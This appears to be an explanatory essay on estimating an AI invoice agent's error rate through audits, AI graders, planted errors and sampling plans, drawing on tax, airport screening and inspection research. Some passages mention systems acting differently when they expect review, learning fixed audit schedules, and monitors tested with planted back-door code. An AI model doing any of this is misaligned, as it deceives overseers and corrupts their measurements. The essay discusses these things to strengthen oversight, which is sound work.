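A company could also have an AI model grade all 10,000 invoices, which costs little but introduces the model's own mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such grades without assuming they are accurate. People audit a random sample of the graded invoices and use the differences between their findings and the model's grades to correct the grades for the rest. The idea comes from survey statistics, where researchers have long used cheap information about a whole population to make estimates from a small sample more precise.

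For the error rate, one version of the formula is

estimate = share of audited invoices that are faulty − λ × (share of audited invoices flagged − share of all invoices flagged)

where "flagged" means that the grader marked the invoice as faulty. If the sample happens to contain more flagged invoices than the month as a whole, it probably contains more faulty ones too, and the formula lowers the estimate. The number λ sets how strongly it reacts. The original method uses λ = 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose λ from the data, so that a poor grader has little influence.

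Suppose the agent gets 100 of the 10,000 invoices wrong. The grader flags 80 of these and 220 correct ones, or 3% of all invoices. Auditors examine 500 invoices and happen to draw too many faulty ones. They find 7 errors (1.4%) in a sample where the grader had flagged 20 (4%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.4 − (4 − 3) = 0.4%, which is further from the true 1% than the audits alone. The best value of λ here is about a quarter, which gives 1.15%.

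Bad luck alone doesn't explain this result, because with λ = 1 the grader's false alarms add so much noise that 500 audits combined with the grades are only as informative as about 220 audits alone. With the best λ, they are as informative as about 620.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when many more items have grades than human reviews, the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the grades and the reviews. For this grader, the saving is 21%. It would rise to only 31% if the grader caught every error but still raised 220 false alarms, and to 80% if it raised no false alarms but still missed 20 errors. For an agent that makes few mistakes, a company should look for a grader that seldom flags correct work.

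Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translations that people had already scored, so they could check each estimate against the full set of human scores. When they used only a language model's scores, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 30% of the time. When they added a small number of human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on those human scores alone.

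Other applications to language models have saved less. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents and found that adding AI grades to 80 audited tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%, equivalent to saving about a tenth of the audits. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes using a model's judgments only on comparisons where it is likely to agree with people, because in its data GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68% of roughly 55,000 comparisons between chatbots.

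Choi and colleagues examined a different way to use an AI grader, in which people's reviews serve only to measure how often the grader is wrong. They paired eight models as test-takers and graders. The grader reduced the number of human reviews in just 6 of 56 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images, even on the assumption that examples of right and wrong answers for testing the grader take no effort to find. The results suggest that many graders are too weak to save much human reviewing, though they don't count directly against the method with an adjustable λ, which can fall back on the audits when the grader is weak. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that a grader no more capable than the model it grades can't cut the number of human reviews by more than half.

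The correction fails if the audited invoices aren't a random sample, or if the company uses the same audits to both train and correct the grader. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call the second mistake double-dipping. The grader does better on invoices it was trained on than on the rest, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. Most versions of the correction also assume that earlier results don't influence which tasks people audit next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) is one of several recent papers that relax this assumption.

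### When the grader shares the agent's blind spots

A grader with the same weaknesses as the agent will pass many of the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when language models graded each other's answers. The graders accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, so they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

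Graders from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so using several of them may not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

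Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and he deliberately included many items on which people were divided. The models would probably make fewer errors on clearer questions. But item difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation, and a similar panel did no better on a different kind of task.

It is unclear how much a company gains by buying its agent and grader from different providers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same provider, which fits poorly with the family effect in the 2025 study. Either way, agreement between an agent and a grader is weaker evidence than it looks.

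A more capable agent may also be better at producing errors that look right. Li had three language models judge code changes by 35 versions of a coding agent, and compared their verdicts with the results of running the software's tests. The graders typically accepted between 40% and 66% of the changes that failed the tests, depending on the grader, and they accepted a larger share from agents that solved more tasks. In one upgrade, the agent's success rate in the tests fell by 0.4 percentage points, but one grader's verdicts showed a rise of 9.6 points. The tests are imperfect, and Li's comparison of existing agents doesn't show that capability caused the false acceptances. Still, an organisation that relied on such a grader could see the agent's record improve with each new version partly because the grader missed more errors.

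Human audits of the previous version don't fix this. When Li used the old version's results to correct the grades of the new one, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The company therefore needs new audits after an update.

Random human audits can find errors that the agent and the grader share. These shared blind spots make the grades less useful but don't bias the combined estimate, as long as the auditors don't have them too. Auditors should therefore reach their own verdict before they see the grade. They should also review invoices that the grader passed, because those include the 20 errors it missed in the example.

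### Random tax audits in the United States

The IRS selects most tax returns for audit because they are likely to contain errors. It also audits a random sample under its National Research Program, which began with returns for 2001. The first round covered about 46,000 returns, weighted toward high incomes so that researchers could draw conclusions about smaller groups, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, and to update the formulas that select returns for its ordinary audits.

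Random audits burden the people selected. Laffie's *National Research Program* reports that the IRS had hoped to settle many cases without a meeting, but examiners sent nearly 90% of them to face-to-face audits. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* (2024) compares the selected taxpayers to "guinea pigs". Even honest taxpayers may have to pay an adviser and spend days gathering documents for research that benefits everyone else.

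Similar complaints pressured the IRS into ending an earlier programme of random audits in the 1990s. After a congressional hearing in 1995, a House committee had proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for people who were randomly audited, but the proposal failed. Once the audits stopped, the IRS had to select its ordinary audits with ageing formulas, which the Taxpayer Advocate Service believes led to more audits of honest taxpayers and less revenue.

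The Service now recommends compensating people whose random audit finds nothing to change. It also suggests waiving any tax the audit turns up, except in cases of fraud, partly because people might be more open with an auditor who can't bill them. For much the same reason, airlines promise not to punish crews for what cockpit observers see. A company that audits its agent's invoices places less of a burden on others, but its clerks may be just as guarded if the audit also exposes what they approved without reading.

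People may not believe that audits were chosen at random. When the IRS audited two former senior FBI officials whom President Trump had often attacked, some suspected a political motive, though Steuerle thought the suspicion would most likely prove unfounded. An organisation can reduce such doubts by recording each random selection in enough detail that an outsider could repeat it.

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the programme's yearly sample fell from about 45,000 returns to about 4,000 because the IRS had fewer resources. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns that claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. Since 2021, about 1,500 of the 4,000 have come from a draw in which every return has a chance of selection. An AI model picks the other 2,500 from returns whose filers seem likely to owe much more tax. The IRS is exploring ways to fill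 the gaps with data from its ordinary audits, but those audits are unrepresentative, so the estimates would depend on how well a model could correct for that.

Even these intensive audits miss a lot of underreporting. Examiners found $145 billion a year of it among individuals for 2014 to 2016, but the IRS estimates that the true figure was $278 billion. If that estimate is right, the audits detected only about half of it by value, so an audit program should also measure how thorough its auditors are.

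The results also take years to arrive. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, and its later projections assume that people are about as honest as they were then. Johnson warned in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the delay of an update due in late 2025 would make it harder to see the effects of new tax laws and staff cuts. Taxpayers' habits may change slowly enough for old audits to remain useful, but an AI agent can change overnight, so a company is better off with a small audit every month than a large one every few years.

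### Errors that random audits miss

Random audits are of little use against very rare disasters. Suppose the agent makes a ruinous payment once in 100,000 invoices, or about once every ten months. If the company audits 500 of its 10,000 invoices a month and auditors find 80% of faults, it has a 4% chance of catching any given ruinous payment. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would need 375,000 audits, which would take more than 60 years. It would do better to require a second approval for any payment large enough to ruin it.

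AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use these models so much that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent afterwards. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate*, 2,000 test runs of a model typically show no failures of the kind being studied, but this doesn't establish how often they happen. The paper's method is to make the failure more common, measure it under those conditions, and use the result to estimate its rate in the original model. Other researchers steer the model towards the failure and then weight each result to correct for the steering, much as Horvitz and Thompson's method corrects for unequal chances of selection. These techniques need access to the model's workings, which a company that rents an agent usually lacks. They also need a definition of the failure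 in advance, so they can't be used for failures nobody has thought of.

Audits also miss faults that appear late. If the agent pays a supplier that turns out months later to be fictitious, an auditor who looked in the first week may have found the paperwork in order. The company can re-audit part of each sample after six months or a year to learn how many faults its first estimates left out.

Finally, a system that acts differently when it expects a review can make audited work look better than the rest. Choosing the sample after the work is done prevents this only if the system can't predict which tasks people will examine.

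## Measuring how many errors the reviewers miss

Even a random audit makes an agent look better than it is if the auditors miss faults. Dividing the estimated number of errors by the auditors' detection probability, d, corrects for this, but the answer depends heavily on d. The invoice company's estimate of 115 errors a month becomes about 144 if auditors catch 80% of faults and about 288 if they catch 40%. The company can't work out d from the audit results alone, so it has to measure d another way.

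### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors the auditors miss is to plant some and count how many they find. Suppose the company mixes 50 faulty invoices into the audit queue over a year, without telling the auditors which ones they are. If the auditors find 40, d is about 0.8.

With 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%, so the corrected total could be from about 128 to 174. That range is small compared with the uncertainty in the 115 itself, which is based on 11 faults, so the company would gain more from extra audits than from extra planted errors.

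Where the company plants the errors affects what the test measures. If it scattered all 50 among a month's 10,000 invoices and auditors opened 5% of those, they would see only two or three of the planted errors. The share found would then measure the chance that anyone catches an error at all, which is the check rate times the detection probability. A manager may well want that number, but it can't be used to correct an audit.

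Planted errors must not take effect. The safest way to plant one is to copy an invoice that has already passed a thorough check, change the date and number so that the copy doesn't look like a duplicate, add the error, and enter the copy in a hidden register. The payment software blocks payment of everything in the register, whatever the reviewer decides. If the company alters a live invoice instead, the software has to hold the payment, restore the original afterwards and send it back for a real review, since the original may contain an error of its own. Planted errors also have to be left out of the reliability record, or they will be counted as the agent's mistakes.

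### Fake weapons in airport scans

Airports have long used this method to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray scan of a passenger's real bag, typically in 1% to 4% of scans. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the machine shows a message after a hit, after a miss, and after an alarm when no image was projected. After a hit, the screener looks at the bag again without the fake threat.

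*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, covering 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

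The projected images were easier to find, though. Screeners found 79% of the covert items and a higher share of the projected images, rising to about 90% over the four years. If the invoice company's planted errors were easier to find than real ones by the same margin, the company would estimate 128 errors a month instead of the more accurate 146.

Even the 79% depends on how hard the testers made the covert tests, and nobody knows which tests most resemble real smuggling attempts. The odds of finding an item were 88% lower in the most complex tests than in the simplest, which would reduce a 90% chance to about 52%.

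Screeners may also have learned to recognise the fakes. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. The airport's two image libraries held about 2,000 images at a time, with each weapon shown from four angles. At the average rate, a screener would have seen more than 2,700 projected images in four years. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the hit rate rose because screening improved or because the pictures became familiar. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate gets close to 90%.

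They also found that telling stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability took about 100 projected images per screener, and nearly 190 once most screeners were scoring high. Fifty planted invoices split among five auditors would give some information about the team's performance but very little about any one auditor's.

Planting errors changes people's behaviour as well as measuring it. Real bombs are extremely rare, and people often miss rare targets, so airports add fake ones to X-ray images partly to keep screeners alert. If a company plants errors for one month, finds that its auditors catch 80% of them, and then stops, it should expect the auditors to catch a smaller share of errors afterwards. Planting about four errors every month avoids this problem and rarely makes errors much more common.

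Using fakes regularly also carries a risk, because a screener who has only ever seen threats as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contained no projected image. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests too. The invoice company could avoid the problem by telling auditors about planted errors only at the end of the month, but this would delay their feedback.

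### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Researchers now test AI reviewers in the same way, often on scientific papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes to test an AI checker, which found 60% of them. In 60 randomly selected papers, the checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263. If the checker also found 60% of the real mistakes, the papers contained about 438 (263 divided by 0.6), or about seven per paper instead of the four that were confirmed.

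That estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, but detection varies widely with the kind of error. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code, reviewing astrophysics papers in a structured format, found 27% of one type of planted error and 91% of another. Its overall detection rate was 61% in that format and 29% in free-form reviews. An organisation therefore needs to measure d again whenever it changes how its AI reviewer works.

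An average detection probability can therefore give the wrong correction. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted invoices have wrong amounts and 25 have wrong tax codes, and auditors find 24 of the wrong amounts (96%) but only 16 of the wrong tax codes (64%). If 19 of the estimated 115 real errors are wrong amounts and 96 are wrong tax codes, the company should divide each number by the detection rate for that type. This gives about 20 wrong amounts and 150 wrong tax codes, or 170 errors in total, compared with the 144 calculated from the overall rate of 80%.

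Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests correcting by type in this way, but his own results show where the method stops working. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If reviewers find none of the planted errors of some type, the correction requires dividing by zero. The company then learns that its reviewers miss that type of error, but it can't estimate how many real ones they missed.

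The score also depends heavily on who writes the errors. AI systems found Litvak's first set so easily that he had to make harder ones, and he doesn't know how well the final set matches the mistakes in real papers. A company can get more realistic errors by reusing ones that its reviewers missed and that were discovered later, for instance through a supplier's complaint. These are still a biased sample, because they exclude errors that nobody ever discovered.

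A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so a test also needs correct work to measure false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes AI agents that write scientific software, with automatic checks and an AI model that reviews their changes. The developers planted 65 defects in copies of the software and added 69 correct changes for comparison. Together, the automatic checks and the AI reviewer stopped 64 of the 65 defects. Of the models they tried as reviewers, the developers chose the one that caught the most defects, 46 of the 47 that reached it, even though it also rejected 40 of the 69 correct changes. When they read its reasons, they found that in two of the 46 cases it had objected to something other than the planted defect.

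There is much less evidence about the people who back up AI reviewers. At the leading AI companies, software monitors screen what internal agents do and pass some of it to staff. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate that people review less than 0.01% of this activity. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all agent activity and reporting the share that gets past both monitors and people. They also suggest planting flawed proposals among the major decisions that people have to authorise. Outside testers have tried such tests on the monitors, but according to the paper, nobody has run or published one on the human reviewers. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment were hired to act as users, not as reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection, because both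 people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Ordinary businesses are getting similar advice. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that banks periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers notice, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Anonymity should make reviewers less inclined to hunt for the planted errors just to protect their scores.

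### Comparing two reviewers

A company can also estimate d without planting anything, by having two people review the same invoices separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. B's ten faults serve as a test of A. Since A found 8 of them, A's detection probability is about 80%, and A's 12 faults suggest a total of 12 / 0.8 = 15. As a formula:

estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

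Together the reviewers found 14 different faults, and the estimated total is 15, so about one remains. With so few faults, chance can change the estimate a lot. If they had both found 6 of the same faults instead of 8, the estimated total would have been 20.

This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspection to 1992. The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If B can see A's notes, they will find more of the same faults and the estimate will be too low. If A concentrates on amounts and B on tax codes, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high.

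The more serious problem is that two reviewers tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones. Suppose there are 40 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, the results look like this:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
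| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Found by at least one | 19.8 | 3.8 | 23.6 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 20 | 24.4 |

The reviewers would conclude that they had missed about one error, when they had missed 16. The formula works for each group separately, but a company rarely knows in advance which errors are hard. Even if it did, both reviewers would find the same hard error only 0.2 times on average, so there would usually be no overlap from which to calculate an estimate. Errors that neither reviewer could recognise don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

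*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) explains that the method's assumptions don't fully hold in software inspections, so it underestimates how many faults remain. The paper proposes adjusting the estimate using past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Four careful reviews of every sampled invoice would be expensive for most companies.

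AI reviewers are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but they resemble one another too closely for the overlap in their findings to show how many errors they miss. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' human maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times. On average, 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another run. By capture-recapture, that would mean each run finds 57% of all the bugs, yet a run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Maintainers have their own habits and blind spots, so 7.6% isn't the true detection probability either, but the gap between the two figures is too large to ignore.

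Using a different model as the second reviewer would help only partly. Other models had an 87% chance of finding one of the maintainers' bugs if all nine runs of Luna had found it, but a 5% chance if none had. A person who tests the software by using it the way its users do would make a better second reviewer than another model reading the same code.

The formula also fails when the reviewers find no defects in common. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a case in which the builder found no defects in a piece of work and a separate auditor found 12. The usual formula would divide by zero here, so the paper applies a standard correction that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives (1 × 13) / 1 − 1 = 12. But when one reviewer finds nothing, the corrected formula always returns the other's count, so it would have given 12 no matter how many defects the auditor had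 missed.

### Inferring misses from differences among inspectors

Many organisations have no planted errors or double reviews, only years of results from different inspectors. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method for such data, called detection controlled estimation. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applies it to more than a thousand inspections of nuclear reactors, and *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) describes the method itself.

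The model has one equation for violations and another for detection. In the simplest version, a case contains a violation with probability p, which depends on features of the case, and the inspector notices it with probability d, which depends on the inspector. As with the clerks' checks, the chance of a recorded violation is p × d, and a clean result means either there was no violation or the inspector missed one. A computer searches for the values of p and d that make the recorded results most likely. If some inspectors find far fewer violations than others in similar cases, the model counts the difference as missed violations.

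Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied a more elaborate version to about 5,300 American tax returns from 1982 and 1985. This version accounts for the possibility that examiners find only part of the income that someone hid. If an examiner finds $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden only that amount, or may have hidden $2,000 and the examiner found half. The model accounts for all such possibilities. For each year, it estimates separate detection rates for the 43 examiners with at least 15 cases.

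Examiners differed widely in how much evasion they detected, and on average they found about half of it. Estimating the true total therefore requires multiplying detected evasion by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. The resulting estimate of unpaid tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the tax authority's own $84.9 billion. The authority had based its figure largely on a different method, in which a second group of examiners rechecked returns with information the first group lacked. This agreement is good evidence for the general size of the correction.

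The method's weak point is that the data contain only the product of p and d. If inspectors record violations in 10% of cases, the true rate could be 20% with half of them caught, or 10% with all of them caught. Differences among inspectors show how good they are relative to one another, but not how good the best ones are. Feinstein gives a version of the model in which the data can't settle this at all. In the other versions, the answer depends on assumptions about the mathematical form of evasion and detection, and he explains that the model in effect identifies the best examiners and measures everyone else against them. The estimated total leaves out any evasion that even the best examiners never find.

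One of Feinstein's results shows how fragile the levels can be. He estimated that examiners detected a smaller share of false deductions than of hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. He found this troubling. If examiners in fact caught every false deduction, the multiplier for 1985 would be 2.77 instead of 1.96.

The method also needs many recorded violations. Examiners found understated income on about two-thirds of the tax returns, but a good AI agent makes few errors. Suppose three auditors each review 1,000 randomly assigned invoices and find 12, 9 and 6 errors. If the auditor who found 12 missed none, the true error rate is 1.2% and the three detect 75% of errors on average. But three equally good auditors would produce a spread at least this wide more than a third of the time, so that auditor may have found more errors only by chance.

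Even with enough data to rank the auditors, the company would still need to know what share of errors the best one misses. Feinstein suggests giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to calibrate the rest, and planted errors could serve the same purpose. If the best auditor found 80% of the planted errors, the estimated error rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.5%, and the average detection probability would fall from 75% to 60%.

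## Rules for lowering and raising the audit rate

A company that can estimate its agent's error rate, and the share of errors its auditors miss, still has to decide how much to check next month. Cutting checks after good results drives the trust loop, but never cutting them wastes money if the agent is reliable. Manufacturers have faced this choice since at least the 1940s, and they settled on written rules for when to reduce inspections after a good record and when to restore them.

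### Dodge's plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, an inspector examines every item until i items in a row have no defects. The inspector then examines only a fraction f of the items until one is found defective, and then goes back to examining every item. Engineers call the plan CSP-1 (for "continuous sampling plan") and i the clearing number.

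Suppose the invoice company adopts the plan with i = 100 and f = 5%, picks the 5% at random, and has clerks who catch every fault. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, the clerks need 173 checks on average to see 100 correct invoices in a row, because each fault restarts the count. They then check one invoice in 20 and find a fault after an average of 100 checks, during which 2,000 invoices go by. A full cycle therefore averages 2,173 invoices, of which the clerks check 273, or 12.6%.

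In general, full checking lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) invoices on average. Sampling lasts 1 / (f × p) invoices, of which the clerks check 1 / p. Dividing the checks in a cycle by the invoices in it gives

average fraction inspected = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that i invoices in a row are sound. It is close to 1 for an excellent agent, so the clerks check little more than the fraction f, and close to 0 for a bad agent, so they check nearly everything.

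If the agent's error rate triples to 3%, the fraction of invoices checked rises from 12.6% to 52.5%. The number of errors that get through rises much less, from 87 to 142 per 10,000 invoices. That number peaks at about 150, when the agent's error rate is roughly 2.5%, and then falls as the clerks come to check and correct almost everything. Under the finance manager's rule in the runaway loop, by contrast, checking could shrink to nothing.

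That peak assumes a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a limit even without this assumption, but with these settings that limit would be much higher. If an agent made no mistakes while clerks checked everything and got every invoice wrong once they started sampling, an average cycle would have 100 correct invoices, 19 wrong ones that got through and one that the clerks caught. Nearly 16% of invoices would go out wrong. Few agents would behave so badly, but the example shows how much the plan depends on work being equally good in both phases.

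### When inspectors miss faults

Clerks who catch only a share d of faults restart full checking less often than they should. Replacing p with p × d in the formula accounts for this.

| | Agent gets 1% wrong | Agent gets 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share checked, if clerks catch every fault | 12.6% | 52.5% |
| Share checked, if clerks catch 40% | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| Errors that get through per 10,000, if clerks catch every fault | 87 | 142 |
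| Errors that get through per 10,000, if clerks catch 40% | 97 | 282 |

When clerks are careless, a threefold rise in errors only doubles the check rate, to about the rate careful clerks would have used before the agent got worse. Nearly all the additional errors get through. There is also no longer a limit on errors, because these clerks miss 60% of faults even when they check everything.

False alarms raise the check rate. If the careless clerks also reject one sound invoice in a hundred, they will check 17.6% of the 1% agent's invoices instead of 7.3%. A high check rate under this plan may therefore mean a bad agent or bad clerks.

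In *Minimum average fraction inspected for continuous sampling plan CSP-1 under inspection error*, Wang and Chen (1997) give formulas for the clearing number that minimizes inspection when inspectors make mistakes. In *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, Barnes, Hood and Giannini examine the plan for Australia's border, where officers inspect samples from consignments that may carry pests. They find that design principles that assume perfect detection don't necessarily reduce risk when officers can miss contamination.

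The invoice company could make up for part of the loss by dividing the clearing number by d, the share of faults that clerks catch. If clerks catch 40% of faults, they would have to find 250 sound invoices in a row instead of 100. They would then check 12.5% of invoices at an error rate of 1% and 52% at 3%, almost the same as careful clerks would. They would still miss 60% of the faults in the invoices they check. The company can make this correction only if it has measured d, for example by planting errors.

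### Rules for batches

Buyers who receive goods in batches use a related system, which inspects a sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has three levels of inspection and these rules for moving between them:

| Change | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
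| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accept at least ten batches in a row with few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one batch, production becomes irregular or delayed, or other conditions call for it |
| Acceptance stops | Inspectors reject five batches under tightened inspection |

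A supplier qualifies for reduced inspection after ten good batches and returns to normal inspection after one bad batch. After the last step in the table, acceptance can resume only when the supplier has corrected the cause, and then under tightened inspection. An international standard, ISO 2859-1, has very similar rules. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* lists the same triggers for tightening, but the move to reduced inspection requires a running score of at least 30.

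Skip-lot sampling goes further by letting some batches through uninspected. Under the final draft of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), inspectors may start skipping when the results for the ten preceding batches meet set criteria. They then inspect two batches in five, chosen at random. To qualify, the supplier also needs a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective controls. An earlier standard devoted to skip-lot sampling, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), requires the supplier and the product to qualify separately. Frameworks that promote an AI agent on its record alone have no equivalent of the supplier requirements.

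Careless inspectors make it easier to qualify for fewer checks under any of these systems. Suppose the invoice company samples 50 invoices from each batch and cuts its checks after clerks find no faults in ten consecutive batches. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong and clerks catch 80% of the faults, there is a 1.8% chance that they find none in the first ten batches. If they catch 40%, the chance is 13.5%.

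ISO describes the purpose of its factory scheme as putting economic and psychological pressure on producers, who lose money when a buyer refuses a batch. The invoice company may also lack this advantage. *Harnessing Enforcement Leverage at the Border to Minimize Biological Risk* models this pressure for imports of live plants. It estimates that inspecting exporters according to their past record, rather than uniformly, would cut the entry rate of infested shipments by a fifth. But the model includes exporters who take more care to avoid inspections. An AI agent doesn't pay for its own inspections, so a company shouldn't expect the same gain unless the agent's developer has something to lose.

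Australia uses this kind of rule at its border. *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, from the government's agricultural research bureau, ABARES, describes a scheme in which importers who consistently meet biosecurity requirements can qualify for fewer interventions. The standards body ASTM describes another plan that lowers the sampling frequency in steps as quality proves superior, and one that reduces the clearing number where sampling less often would save nothing.

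### How long a change goes unnoticed

Dodge's formula gives the average amount of checking but not how soon a company would notice that its agent had become worse. Statisticians call that problem change detection. A standard method, CuSum (cumulative sum), keeps a running score of the evidence for a change.

Suppose auditors catch 80% of faults, and the company wants to know when its agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. A check is three times as likely to find a fault after the change, so each fault found adds the logarithm of 3, about 1.10, to a running score. A check that finds no fault is slightly less likely after the change, so it subtracts 0.016. The score never drops below zero, and the company investigates when it passes 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000. This threshold keeps false alarms to at most one per 10,000 checks on average.

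After the change, each check raises the score by about 0.0105 on average, so an alarm takes roughly 9.2 / 0.0105 = 880 checks. How long that is in months depends on how many invoices the company audits:

| Audits per month | Delay if auditors catch 80% of faults | Delay if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (every invoice) | 3 days | 5 days |
| 500 | 1.8 months | 3.5 months |
| 200 | 4.4 months | 8.8 months |
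| 100 | 8.8 months | 18 months |

Halving the audits doubles the delay, and so does halving the share of faults that auditors catch. Doubling the audits therefore doesn't shorten the delay if it makes auditors half as thorough. Lowering the threshold enough to produce ten times as many false alarms would shorten the delay by only a quarter.

During the delay, an agent whose error rate has risen from 1% to 3% makes 200 additional errors a month. That adds up to about 350 additional errors before the alarm at 500 audits a month, and about 1,760 at 100 audits a month.

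These figures assume a constant audit rate. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, show how to do better by using the score to determine when to check. When the score falls below zero, the observer skips some observations, and the score rises by a fixed step for each one skipped. Checking resumes when it reaches zero. More reassuring evidence leads to a longer break, and a cap can limit its length.

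With the invoice figures, the company could choose a step that lets auditors skip 19 invoices after each sound one, so that they check one in 20 until they find a fault. A fault raises the score to 1.10, and the auditors then check every invoice until 68 sound ones have brought it back down. This is very close to Dodge's plan. The main difference is that each new fault adds to the score from earlier ones instead of restarting the count.

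By a rough calculation, the auditors would check about 10% of invoices while the agent was performing normally. After the error rate tripled, they would raise the alarm within about 2,000 invoices, or six days. The same number of checks spread evenly over time would take more than 8,000 invoices to do it. (In practice the company should pick the one in 20 at random, since an agent or a clerk could learn a fixed schedule.)

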